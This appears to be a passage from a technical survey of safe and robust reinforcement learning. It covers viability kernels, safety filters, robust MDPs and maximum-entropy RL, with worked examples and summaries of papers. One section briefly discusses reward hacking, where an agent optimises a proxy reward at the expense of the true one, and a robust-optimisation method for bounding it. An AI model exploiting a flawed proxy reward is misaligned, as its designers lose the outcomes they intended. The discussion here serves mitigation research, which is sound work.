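Suppose one of the Hall's four rooms and one of the Lottery's eight are pits, and falling into a pit is the only way to fail. The Lottery involves chance, so we need to extend the definition of a viable action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) counts an action as safe only if every state it might lead to is in the kernel.

| Door | Viable actions | Share of actions that are viable | Chance of failure, random action | Chance of failure, best action |
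|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Corridor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Hall has the most viable actions, but the Corridor has the largest share of actions that are viable. An agent that acts at random fails one time in four in the Hall and never in the Corridor. If the danger is instead that an action will stop working, the Hall is better, since it would still have at least two viable actions and the Corridor would have none. Whether the number or the share is the better measure of safety therefore depends on what is likely to go wrong.

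The Lottery has no viable actions because the strict definition treats a one-in-eight risk of failure like certain failure. Yet a random agent is half as likely to fail there as in the Hall. A common remedy is to count a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The Lottery then counts as viable once δ reaches 1/8. The time limit matters because small risks add up. With a 0.1% risk of failure on each step, the chance of surviving a thousand steps is 37%.

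### Keeping a machine inside the kernel

Trimming goes through every state, which is impossible for most real machines, so engineers use other methods to find the kernel or a safe part of it.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the whole kernel from a safety margin ℓ(x), which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives the value of a state as

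V(x) = max over controls of [min over time of ℓ(xₜ)].

V is the smallest margin the machine will have along its way if it does all it can to keep that margin large. For a car approaching a wall, ℓ is the distance to the wall, and V is the distance that would remain after braking as hard as possible. At 20 metres per second, V is 10 metres when the wall is 50 metres away, and negative when it is 30 metres away. Computing V on a grid becomes harder with each added dimension. With 100 points in each dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for a car with only a position and a speed, but a trillion for a machine with six such quantities. Zheng and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at about four dimensions, unless the problem splits into simpler parts.

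A control barrier function is a cheaper alternative. An engineer chooses a function B that is zero or more throughout some safe set, and then allows only actions that satisfy

B(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × B(present state),

where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.2, a margin of 10 can fall to 8 on the next step and to 6.4 on the one after, but never below zero. The hard part is finding a suitable B. Distance to the wall alone would not do, because a fast car can be ten metres away with no braking strong enough to satisfy the condition for long. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, notes that barrier functions generally cover only part of the kernel, so they also rule out some states that are safe.

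Either method can serve as a safety filter, which checks each action another controller proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. The filter may switch to a backup such as emergency braking, or it may choose the safe action closest to the proposed one. The other controller can then be almost anything, including a neural network that nobody fully understands. But *Physical AI* (2026) points out that safe switching needs enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and in the switch itself, so a filter that acts only at the edge of the kernel acts too late.

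How a filter uses its backup also affects how much it forbids. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares several filters on a simulated vehicle passing a round obstacle. Two of them accept a state only if the vehicle could safely start its backup manoeuvre at once or almost at once, so they reject many states from which it could safely carry on for a while and start the manoeuvre later. A filter called gatekeeper accepts more of these states because it searches for a suitable time to switch to the backup.

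Zheng and colleagues list further problems. A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, so a filter whose model leaves out ice may fail on an icy road. A robot may hardly move if its filter assumes the worst possible behavior from everyone nearby. A controller trained with a filter may never learn to avoid the mistakes that the filter corrects.

Viability also matters for machines that plan ahead. In model predictive control, a machine plans a fixed number of steps, carries out the first one and then plans again. If a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and plans only one second ahead, its plans show no collision until the wall is 20 metres away, but it needs 40 metres to stop. To prevent this, engineers require every plan to end in a state from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely, such as being parked. On the next step, the machine can follow the rest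 of the old plan and add one more action that keeps it in the set of such states. It therefore always has at least one acceptable plan, a property called recursive feasibility. As with filters, this holds only if the world behaves as the model predicts.

### Plans that wait

A filter that reacts to danger can't help if it detects the danger after the machine has entered the inevitable failure set. A driver who can't tell whether another car will give way has to act before finding out. Contingency planning handles this with a tree-shaped plan. The trunk is a sequence of actions that suits every outcome under consideration, and each branch continues it for one outcome. The planner minimises the probability-weighted average cost of the branches, while keeping every branch safe and requiring all branches to use the same actions until the driver can tell the outcomes apart.

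Zheng and colleagues find that engineers mostly design cars to react to internal faults, such as a broken sensor, after detecting them, but increasingly use branching plans for other people's behaviour. A broken sensor can usually be detected by the time the car must respond, whereas another driver may not yet have decided what to do.

Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues tested such plans in 100 simulated merges into traffic (*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, 2025). A neural network predicted several possible movements for each of three other vehicles. For each prediction, their planner worked out a corridor of positions that the car could safely reach. It then combined corridors that largely overlapped and gave each remaining corridor its own branch of the plan.

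| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for the likeliest prediction | 87 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 |
| One plan for the four likeliest predictions | 87 | 13 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Branching plan with two corridors | 96 | 4 | 0 | 8.2 |

The planner that used only the most likely prediction sometimes crashed. The planner that needed one plan to satisfy four predictions was safe but often abandoned the merge. The branching planner avoided both problems because it could plan to choose after more information arrived. A version with a separate branch for each of four predictions merged 92 times and collided once, but it took 233 milliseconds per plan, too slow for a car that replans every 100 milliseconds. Planning with corridors took about 64 milliseconds.

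No collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, and the other vehicles were simulated drivers following a standard model. But the comparison is good evidence that the ability to wait can improve both safety and speed.

The time an agent can wait before choosing is also limited. At a simulated intersection, the planner needed 1.7 seconds to predict with enough confidence what the other vehicles would do, but the car could keep both of its chosen corridors open for only 0.9 seconds. After that, one corridor would require it to speed up and the other to brake. The planner replaced the faster corridor with a more cautious one that allowed the longer wait. The car then crossed safely, which it failed to do without this change.

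Bouzidi and colleagues assume that all uncertainty ends at one moment. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows a plan to branch several times, as each driver's intention becomes clear.

### Learning the filter during training

Most of these methods need a model of the machine or a set of states already known to be safe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn a viability filter while the agent is still learning its task. The agent starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure. It uses the data to train several neural networks to predict what each action will do, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that their predictions are unreliable.

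The filter trains entirely inside this learned model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the agent avoids failure and regions where the model is unreliable, and a large penalty when the agent leaves the permitted area. In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a boundary and forbids those on one side. A further penalty discourages it from forbidding more than necessary. The agent then practises its task in the real environment with the filter in place, and the new data make the model reliable over a larger area. The filter can therefore permit more in the next round, whereas an empowerment-seeking agent may avoid unfamiliar regions permanently.

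Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a cart-pole task with a goal near the physical limits, and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables and six actions. Over ten runs of each task, the method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with. On the cart-pole task, it failed at most once per run. It performed the tasks at least as well as the other safety methods, though a similar learner with no safety mechanism earned more reward.

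This is a large improvement for a method that starts with no model. However, the count excludes failures during initial data collection. The walking robot's performance also stopped improving early, apparently because the agent was slow to extend the reliable region in so many dimensions. The filter does not guarantee safety, because it is safe only where the learned model is accurate.

### Enough options or as many as possible

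Viability requires an agent to keep one acceptable future, whereas empowerment and POWER reward keeping more. With the pits in place, both the Hall and the Corridor are viable, so a viability filter would allow either door. An empowerment-seeking agent would still choose the Hall and value it at 2 bits, because it counts the pit as one of four distinct outcomes. Viability is the better guide to avoiding the pit, but it does not measure the loss of choice in the Corridor, where the agent has nothing to decide. Similarly, the spaceship at height 3 is viable because it can hover forever, even though it can never climb back to height 4.

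This indifference is useful when the agent has a task. If a prize lies in the Corridor's room, a filter lets the agent collect it. The drawback is that someone has to define failure, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary. A robot locked in a cupboard with a charger counts as viable unless its designer listed confinement as a failure.

Elango, Sarsılmaz and Açıkmeşe (2025), in *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization*, go beyond viability by maximising the number of targets that a vehicle can still reach, added up over time:

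maximise |J₁| + |J₂| + … + |J_N|,

where J_k is the set of targets still within reach at step k. Their example is a spacecraft landing on Mars, which cannot tell from high up which sites are smooth enough. Suppose there are four sites and ten steps. A path that keeps all four within reach for five steps, two for the next three and one for the last two scores 20 + 6 + 2 = 28. A path that heads early for one site, and keeps the others within reach for only two steps, scores 8 + 8 = 16. Both paths are viable if the chosen site turns out to be smooth, but the first leaves more time to find out.

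Keeping more sites within reach usually burns more fuel, so Elango and colleagues also limit the total fuel each path can use. Without that limit, a spacecraft could burn so much fuel postponing its choice that it had too little left to deal with anything unexpected on the way down.

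## What it means for an agent to be robust

A spacecraft that keeps four landing sites within reach can land elsewhere if one of them has boulders, but the extra sites may not help if a thruster jams. Anyone who claims that an agent is robust therefore needs to specify what the agent preserves, against which disturbances, and compared with what.

An agent can be robust at completing a task without being robust at protecting its own hardware. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, compared 23 learning algorithms under 273 different disturbances. In their tests, two controllers for a robot arm both scored 99.6% at opening a drawer, but one kept the strain on its joints within the allowed amount in 84% of trials and the other never did.

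Another robot used camera images to put a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% when the images were blurred. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as blurring did but barely reduced performance, so the size of a disturbance is a poor guide to its effect.

An agent can be more robust than others and still perform badly. Algorithms designed for robustness beat standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the most severe, but the scores of both groups fell as the disturbances grew.

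### What an agent can preserve

The most common formal definition concerns the worst case. In a robust MDP, the agent does not know the true transition probabilities, only a set 𝒫 of models that might be true, called the uncertainty set. It looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of [min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)],

where R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if P is the true model. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary then picks the model that is worst for it.

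The uncertainty set can come from data. Suppose the soda-can robot has searched 20 times on a low battery and returned safely 18 times. If p is the probability of a safe return, the expected reward of searching is 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3, while waiting earns 1. The best estimate of p is 0.9, which makes searching worth 1.5. But the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.77, where searching is worth 0.85, so a robust robot waits. After 90 safe returns in 100 searches, the lower end is 0.84, so searching is worth at least 1.2 and the robot searches.

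A second kind of robustness is keeping within a limit despite noise. Chen and colleagues use the standard form, in which the expected total cost must not exceed a budget d. An agent can meet this requirement without achieving anything, as a car could by staying parked. The budget also permits rare disasters because it applies to the average. With d = 1, an agent may incur no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the next.

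Stability is different again, because it concerns whether a system stays where it is. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (Bramson, 2008) defines the stability of a state as the probability of still being in it on the next step, and its resilience as the probability of returning to it. A robot lying on the floor with a flat battery is stable, while one that often trips but always gets up is less stable on its feet but resilient. *Stable or Robust? What's the Difference?* (Jen) argues that robustness concerns whether a feature of a system persists under kinds of disturbance that stability theory doesn't consider. For example, a pendulum that settles down after any small push might not keep time if its rod were bent.

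Bramson also counts how many outcomes, from a chosen list, a system can still reach. No transition can increase this number, because anything the system can reach later, it can already reach now. An agent that loses an option therefore cannot regain it unless the world itself changes.

Robustness can also mean good average performance across many environments. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 in nine environments and 0 in a tenth, while another scores 0.8 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 0.81, but the second does better in the worst case. Most benchmark scores are averages, and they depend on which environments the designers included.

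Finally, an agent may need to tolerate a mistake in its reward. Designers usually train an agent on a proxy, a reward that only approximates what they want. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the max-min idea to rewards instead of transitions. They start with a reference policy that people already know and assume that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy in the situations which that policy encounters. They then maximise the agent's return under the worst reward that fits this assumption. The true reward gained over the reference policy, in standard deviations, is at least

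r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy. Suppose r = 0.8 and m = 1. If χ² = 2, the agent gains at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 in true reward. If χ² = 5, the bound is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the agent may be doing worse than the reference policy even though its proxy reward is the same in both cases. The bound gives no guarantee for situations the reference policy never encounters, since the true reward there could be anything.

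### The spoiled room

The example of the three doors, even without the Lottery, shows how the same options can help against one disturbance and not another. Suppose the Hall's four rooms give rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the Corridor's room gives 0.9. The Corridor is better if nothing goes wrong.

Now suppose that any one of the five rooms may be spoiled and worth nothing. The agent learns which one only after going through a door, but before choosing a room. In the Hall, the worst case is that the 0.8 room is spoiled and the agent takes the 0.6 room instead. In the Corridor, the worst case is 0, because the agent has no other room to choose.

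Suppose instead that no room is spoiled but a fault scrambles the agent's actions in the Hall, so that it enters each room with probability 1/4. It then averages (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)/4 = 0.575. The Corridor still yields 0.9.

| What goes wrong | Hall | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| One room is spoiled and the agent sees which (worst case) | 0.6 | 0 |
| One room is spoiled and the agent can't see which (worst case for a fixed choice) | 0 | 0 |
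| The Hall's actions are scrambled (average) | 0.575 | 0.9 |

The Hall's extra rooms help when the agent learns about the disturbance before it has to choose and can still carry out its choice. An agent that cannot see which room is spoiled gets some protection by choosing at random. If it picks among the three best rooms with suitable probabilities, it can expect at least 0.41 whichever room is spoiled. The rooms must also fail separately, because four rooms are no better than one if a burst pipe floods the whole Hall.

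Whether the Hall is the more robust choice also depends on what "robust" means. Suppose that one of the five rooms is spoiled with probability q, and that each is equally likely to be spoiled. The Hall then yields 0.8 − 0.04q on average and the Corridor yields 0.9 − 0.18q, so the Hall has the higher average only if q is above about 0.71. But an agent that maximises its worst case chooses the Hall however small q is.

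An agent can sometimes get the information it needs by acting. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1, the other leads to a state that gives no reward, and both states lead back to the start. The agent doesn't know which action leads to which state, but this never changes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past picks at random every time and earns 2.37. A policy that picks at random once and then uses what it learned earns 4.29. The second policy does better in the worst case because the agent can still change its choice after seeing the first result.

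### Errors in the option measure

The scrambled Hall creates another problem for an agent that seeks empowerment, since it can act only on the empowerment it believes it has. The Hall's true empowerment is now zero, but the agent will still value it at 2 bits until it corrects its model. An agent that seeks reward would notice that it was receiving less.

Too little data can have the same effect. Salge and colleagues warn that when an agent has very few samples, each action may seem to have its own single result. Measured empowerment then reaches its maximum everywhere and no longer distinguishes between states. Suppose an agent presses each of the Lottery's four buttons once. There is a 41% chance that it lands in four different rooms. If it then assumes that each button always leads to the room it saw, it will conclude that the Lottery has 2 bits of empowerment, as much as the Hall. It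 will get the true value, zero, only if all four presses lead to the same room, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening.

Learned estimates can also be much too low, because many methods measure only what the agent's current policy can do, as *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) points out.

These errors make option-preserving agents vulnerable in a way that the usual robustness tests can miss. A test that disturbs the world and measures the agent's return shows whether performance fell, but not whether the agent misjudged its options or judged them correctly and could do no better.

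### Why large uncertainty sets make agents timid

Adding a model to the uncertainty set, an obvious response to model error, can never raise a policy's worst-case return and may lower it. Suppose the agent can stay outside the doors and receive a guaranteed return of 0.1, but can't rule out a flood that would spoil all five rooms. The worst-case return behind either door is then 0, so the agent stays outside. It does so even if the chance of a flood is one in a million, because the max-min formula doesn't weight models by how likely they are.

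*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) identifies where this leads for a common type of set, which contains every model within some distance of the agent's best estimate. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Once it reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest transition probability in the estimate, the agent plans as if the worst possible path were certain. In the Lottery, p is 1/8, so the threshold is three bits, and beyond that the agent treats the worst of the eight rooms as the one it will get. When the distance is very small, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

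*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) shows that, with a fixed amount of data, a smaller set of possibilities for the agent to plan against gives a tighter bound on the agent's error but less confidence that the bound holds.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Most algorithms assume rectangularity, which in its basic form lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities in each state independently. This makes the problem much easier to solve. Without such structure, as Grand-Clément shows, even calculating the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. But a delivery drone that assumes rectangularity must prepare for a headwind in every street, even if the wind would have to blow from the north in one street and from the south in the next. *Robust Markov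 Decision Process* (2018) reduces this excess caution by making all the transition probabilities depend on a few shared factors, such as a single wind.

More recent work tries to make an agent cautious only where it has a reason to be. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds the uncertainty set from several plausible models, so that it is larger when they disagree. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sets that make the agent's estimates more pessimistic where data are scarce. Other researchers avoid specifying a set and train the agent against a second network that learns to disturb it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that walking agents trained this way keep their centre of gravity lower, which is a useful kind of caution, but the method gives no formal guarantee.

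Another remedy, used in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026), is to judge a policy by its regret, the gap between its reward and the reward of the best policy for the true model. In the flood example, an agent that stays outside has a regret of 0.8 if there is no flood, since the Corridor would have given it a reward of 0.9. An agent that goes through either door has a regret of at most 0.1, so an agent that minimises its largest regret goes in.

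Engelen and colleagues also let the agent prepare several policies in advance and choose among them as it learns about its surroundings. Suppose a motor slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1, and the agent fails with a probability equal to the squared difference between the slip and the agent's setting. If the only setting is 1/2, the agent's largest regret is 1/4. If it can choose among 0, 1/2 and 1, its largest regret falls to 1/16, and with five settings it falls to 1/64.

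In a simulated data centre with uncertain cooling, the largest observed regret fell from 14.3 with one policy to 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. The single policy was already good, since 14.3 is less than 1% of the maximum return of 2,080. These figures assume that the agent picks the best policy in its portfolio, which takes time to identify. After 10,000 trials, the agent had found the best of ten policies only about half the time, though the one it recommended was usually almost as good. A larger portfolio reduces the loss from a poor match, but the agent has more to learn before it can choose well.

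## Whether keeping options open makes an agent robust

A portfolio of policies helps because somebody prepared each policy with a disturbance in mind. A bolder claim is that an agent will be robust simply because it keeps its options open. Most of the evidence comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the ordinary reward. The agent maximises

expected sum over t of [r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(A|sₜ)],

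where H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of its policy in state sₜ and the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with no reward it is the maximum occupancy principle with β = 0. Engineers use it widely, especially in an algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC), mainly because varied actions help an agent explore.

The formulas for the maximum occupancy principle still apply once Q, the value of an action, includes the action's reward. Researchers in this field usually write them with natural logarithms, so the value of a state is α ln Σ exp(Q/α), and four equally likely actions have an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats instead of two bits.

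Without the bonus, an agent prefers the Corridor, which has a reward of 0.9, to the Hall, whose four rooms have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With the bonus at α = 1, the agent prefers the Hall, which is now worth ln(e^0.8 + e^0.6 + e^0.5 + e^0.4) = 1.97, while the Corridor is still worth 0.9. The preference switches at α just under 0.2. Once in the Hall, the α = 1 agent picks the 0.8 room only 31% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.60. But if one room's reward drops to zero and the agent can't tell which, it still expects at least 0.35, whereas an agent that always picked the 0.8 room might get nothing.

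### What the theorem guarantees

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that protection of this kind follows from the objective. They start with an adversary who looks at the agent's policy and then changes the rewards from r to r̃. For a single choice, the adversary must satisfy

ln Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε,

where ε is its budget. The lowest expected reward it can force on the agent is then

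E[r] + H(A) − ε.

Each unit of entropy therefore raises the guaranteed reward by one unit, and the maximum-entropy policy (with α = 1) has the best guarantee. In the Hall, spoiling the best room requires a budget of ln(e^0.8 + 3) = 1.65. The agent's expected reward is 0.60 and its entropy is 1.37, so the guarantee is 0.60 + 1.37 − 1.65 = 0.32. This is slightly less than 0.35 because the adversary can do more damage with the same budget by making every room worth 0.32.

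Their main theorem concerns changes in what actions do. It requires positive rewards, and the agent must train on a pessimistic version of the reward it cares about:

r̄ = (1/T) ln r + H(S′|s,a),

where T is the number of steps and the second term is the uncertainty about the next state. Let J be the maximum-entropy objective computed with r̄. Then for every model in a certain set around the training environment, the agent's return under the original reward r, including its entropy bonus, is at least T × exp(J). Raising J therefore raises a lower bound on the worst case.

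The proof converts changes in probabilities into changes in rewards. Suppose a transition had probability 1/2 in training and the adversary reduces it to 1/4. The transition now contributes half as much to the expected return, which is equivalent to subtracting ln 2 on a logarithmic scale. The first result already covers adversaries who subtract from rewards.

The logarithm makes the agent avoid low rewards. Rewards of 1 and 9 have a larger sum than two rewards of 4, but their logarithms have a smaller sum (2.20 versus 2.77), so an agent trained on r̄ prefers the steady pair. The second term attracts the agent to places where the outcome is already uncertain, which an adversary should find harder to exploit. Adding the policy's entropy to this term gives the maximum occupancy objective with equal weights on actions and states, which favours the Lottery.

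Eysenbach and Levine also show that the set of models is not trivially small, because the adversary's budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy over the episode. If a policy has ten bits of entropy, the adversary's budget it can withstand is at least ten bits.

However, as the paper notes, the theorem gives no guarantee for the reward used in training. It gives a guarantee for r when the agent trains on r̄, but in practice people nearly always train on the task reward itself. If the noise is the same in every state, training on r gives a guarantee for exp(T × r) instead. In a ten-step task, a step that brings in two cans would then count about 22,000 times as much as a step that brings in one, so an agent could score well by bringing in two cans once and nothing afterwards.

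The set of models also leaves out some ordinary disturbances. In the paper's example of a system with Gaussian noise, the adversary can shift the motion only if it also makes the motion noisier, so the set excludes a steady wind without extra turbulence. A higher temperature does not help in every respect, because for a fixed training reward it shrinks the set of altered rewards that the first result covers.

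*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) further limits the theorem's reach by proving that an entropy bonus, whether for actions, states visited or both, cannot exactly solve any robust MDP with uncertain transition probabilities. This is compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's result, because a policy that maximises a lower bound on worst-case return need not maximise the worst-case return itself. The paper also finds that action entropy protects against an adversary with local information, and state entropy against one with global information. The difference matters when a disturbance affects one place, because an agent can vary its actions a great deal and still go through the same corridor every time.

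### Obstacles that appear after training

In Eysenbach and Levine's best-known experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. They then put a barrier of three small blocks roughly halfway along the direct route. They compared two agents that had the same code but different entropy coefficients, 0.01 and 0.00001, over 100 episodes each. The agent with the higher coefficient used many routes and often got around the barrier, while the other had learned a single route and almost always hit it.

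They also moved the puck in a random direction 20 steps into an episode. Agents with different temperatures did equally well without this disturbance, but only the agent with the highest temperature coped with large displacements. In another test, a robot had to put a peg in a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst hole position for each policy. The maximum-entropy agent and the agent it was compared with both succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded, and neither agent succeeded when it moved farther.

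Adding random noise to an ordinary policy does not have the same effect as maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent moved precisely past penalized areas at the start, then varied its route where there was more room, and it often got round a new obstacle there. An ordinary agent with added noise could also get round the obstacle, but only by straying into the penalized areas.

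These experiments are good evidence that an agent which has learned several ways to do a task can lose one of them and still succeed. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the agents seem to have trained on the ordinary rewards. The variety also helps only to a limited extent, since an agent that picks routes at random and doesn't respond to the barrier succeeds only as often as it picks an open one.

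### Keeping away from the edge

An agent can also be robust in the sense of staying safe when its own actions go wrong. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, connect this kind of robustness to the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure can still be avoided. If an agent may use only viable actions, the entropy of its policy in a state s cannot exceed

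ln(number of viable actions in s).

A state with four viable actions allows an entropy of up to 1.39, one with three allows up to 1.10, and one with a single viable action allows none. An agent with an entropy bonus therefore loses part of that bonus whenever it enters a state where many actions would be fatal. The states that lead there are also less valuable to the agent, though the reduction is smaller.

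The agent's total future entropy depends on where its actions lead, unlike Heim and colleagues' count of viable actions. An action adds to this total only to the extent that the agent would use it, and any loss of entropy that follows reduces the total.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the effect in a small grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row. The agent starts at the bottom left, tries to reach the right-hand column, and receives a reward of −1 for each step. A fence removes any action that would take it over the cliff. As they raised the temperature, the agent's most likely path moved further from the cliff and took more steps.

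A rough calculation shows why. Crossing directly above the cliff takes the agent through three squares with three available actions each. Going one row higher takes one extra step but allows four actions in each square, which adds up to 3 × (1.39 − 1.10) = 0.86 to the objective for each unit of temperature. If the agent gained the full amount, the benefit would outweigh the extra step once the temperature exceeded about 1.2. At very high temperatures the agent no longer goes to the target. An agent that maximised only entropy headed for the top left corner and stayed away from the target.

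They then tested agents trained with SAC on two standard tasks. In the first, a pendulum starts upright and receives more reward the closer it gets to 40 degrees, but its motor is too weak to hold it there, and it fails if it reaches 90 degrees. In the second, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The agents trained without noise, but in the tests Massiani and colleagues added a random error of up to the stated size. Each agent took its most likely action at every step of the tests. The table shows how often the agents avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs.

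| Temperature | Pendulum, no error | Pendulum, error up to 1.0 | Pendulum, error up to 1.6 | Hopper, no error | Hopper, error up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

The pendulum's motor has a range of −2 to 2, so an error of 1.6 is large. The improvement is substantial, although the highest temperature is not the best in either task. At higher temperatures, however, the pendulum stood more upright but earned less reward, and the hopper moved more slowly. Some hoppers stood still, which counts as success in this test because they did not fall.

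Massiani and colleagues observed a link between an agent's total future entropy, which they define as a kind of robustness, and its ability to survive errors in its actions, but they acknowledge that they did not prove it. They do prove that raising the temperature never lowers the total entropy that the best safe policy collects, as one would expect when entropy is rewarded more. They also prove that a large enough penalty for failure makes an unconstrained agent behave almost exactly like one confined to viable actions, and makes its most likely action safe. None of these proofs covers errors in the agent's actions.

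The penalty for going over the cliff has to grow with the temperature. With the fence removed, an agent that went over stayed there forever but could still choose among four actions, none of which did anything, so it kept collecting the full entropy bonus. At a high enough temperature, any fixed penalty was too small to deter it. This is the problem Kiefer raised about death and entropy. Many standard tasks partly avoid it by ending the episode at failure, which stops the bonus.

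### When freedom leads the wrong way

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that the entropy bonus can lead an agent to choose failure. In the paper's simplest example, every action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, any negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. In the good state, the agent earns 1 if it picks a number between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it gets −1 whatever it picks.

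An ordinary agent has no difficulty here, because it can earn 1 in the good state and only −1 in the bad one. For a maximum-entropy agent with α = 1, ignoring discounting, the values are

good state: ln(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.61

bad state: ln(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.31

so the agent prefers the bad state. In the good state it has to stay within a range of width 0.2, which has an entropy of ln 0.2 = −1.61. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities.) In the bad state it can use the whole range, with an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69. The difference in entropy is 2.30, which outweighs the difference in reward of 2.

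The exact maximum-entropy policy would go to the bad state about 57% of the time. SAC did so almost every time, because it represents the policy as a single bell curve and so has to put most of the probability on one side. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

Lowering the temperature below about 0.87 would make the good state preferable in this example. But Zhang and colleagues prove that no temperature is safe in every problem. They take any decision problem with continuous actions and insert extra states in which one range of actions leads onward and another leads to a dead end. By adjusting the ranges and the reward at the dead end, they can make the best maximum-entropy policy follow any pattern of actions at the step before, without changing the best ordinary policy. If they do this throughout the problem, the maximum-entropy agent does as badly as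 the worst policy in the original problem. More training would not help, because the fault is in the objective. The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are.

The same arithmetic suggests where to expect trouble. Suppose that a good path requires precision for n steps, with only a fraction f of the possible actions acceptable on each, while a bad path lets the agent do anything for just as long. Ignoring discounting, the agent prefers the good path only if it earns at least

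α × n × ln(1/f)

more than the bad one. With α = 0.2 and f = 1/10, the good path must earn an extra 0.46 per step. If the agent has to set four motors with that precision at once, f is 1/10,000 and the extra reward must be 1.84 per step.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, with a temperature of 0.2, to PPO on six simulated control tasks. SAC did worse on the three with the most demanding dynamics: steering a vehicle along a path at high speed, flying a quadrotor by setting each rotor's speed, and walking with a four-legged robot. It did better on three simpler tasks, including the hopper. SAC always failed on the realistic quadrotor task, but it learned well in an easier version with simplified dynamics and only two quantities to control.

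They also looked at moments of failure. In one, the vehicle was about to leave its path, and only a small range of actions would have brought it back. PPO braked and steered towards the path, while SAC continued forward and steered further away. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network on SAC's own experience to estimate the value of each action without the entropy bonus. This network found the small range of good actions, so SAC's data was good enough to learn a better choice.

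SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Zhang and colleagues came closer to doing so by modifying SAC to ignore the entropy bonus whenever the values with and without it differed greatly. This change mostly corrected the mistakes on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. Automatically tuning a single temperature for all states helped in some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still performed worse than PPO. The problem therefore seems to be rewarding entropy in states that require precision.

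The bonus also helped in some tasks for much the same reason. In one, an agent had to get round a wall. PPO learned only to move up to the wall, because that brought the agent closer to the goal, while SAC tried enough other actions to find the way round. But an agent that learns a task more easily does not necessarily cope better with later disturbances.

### Noisy sensors

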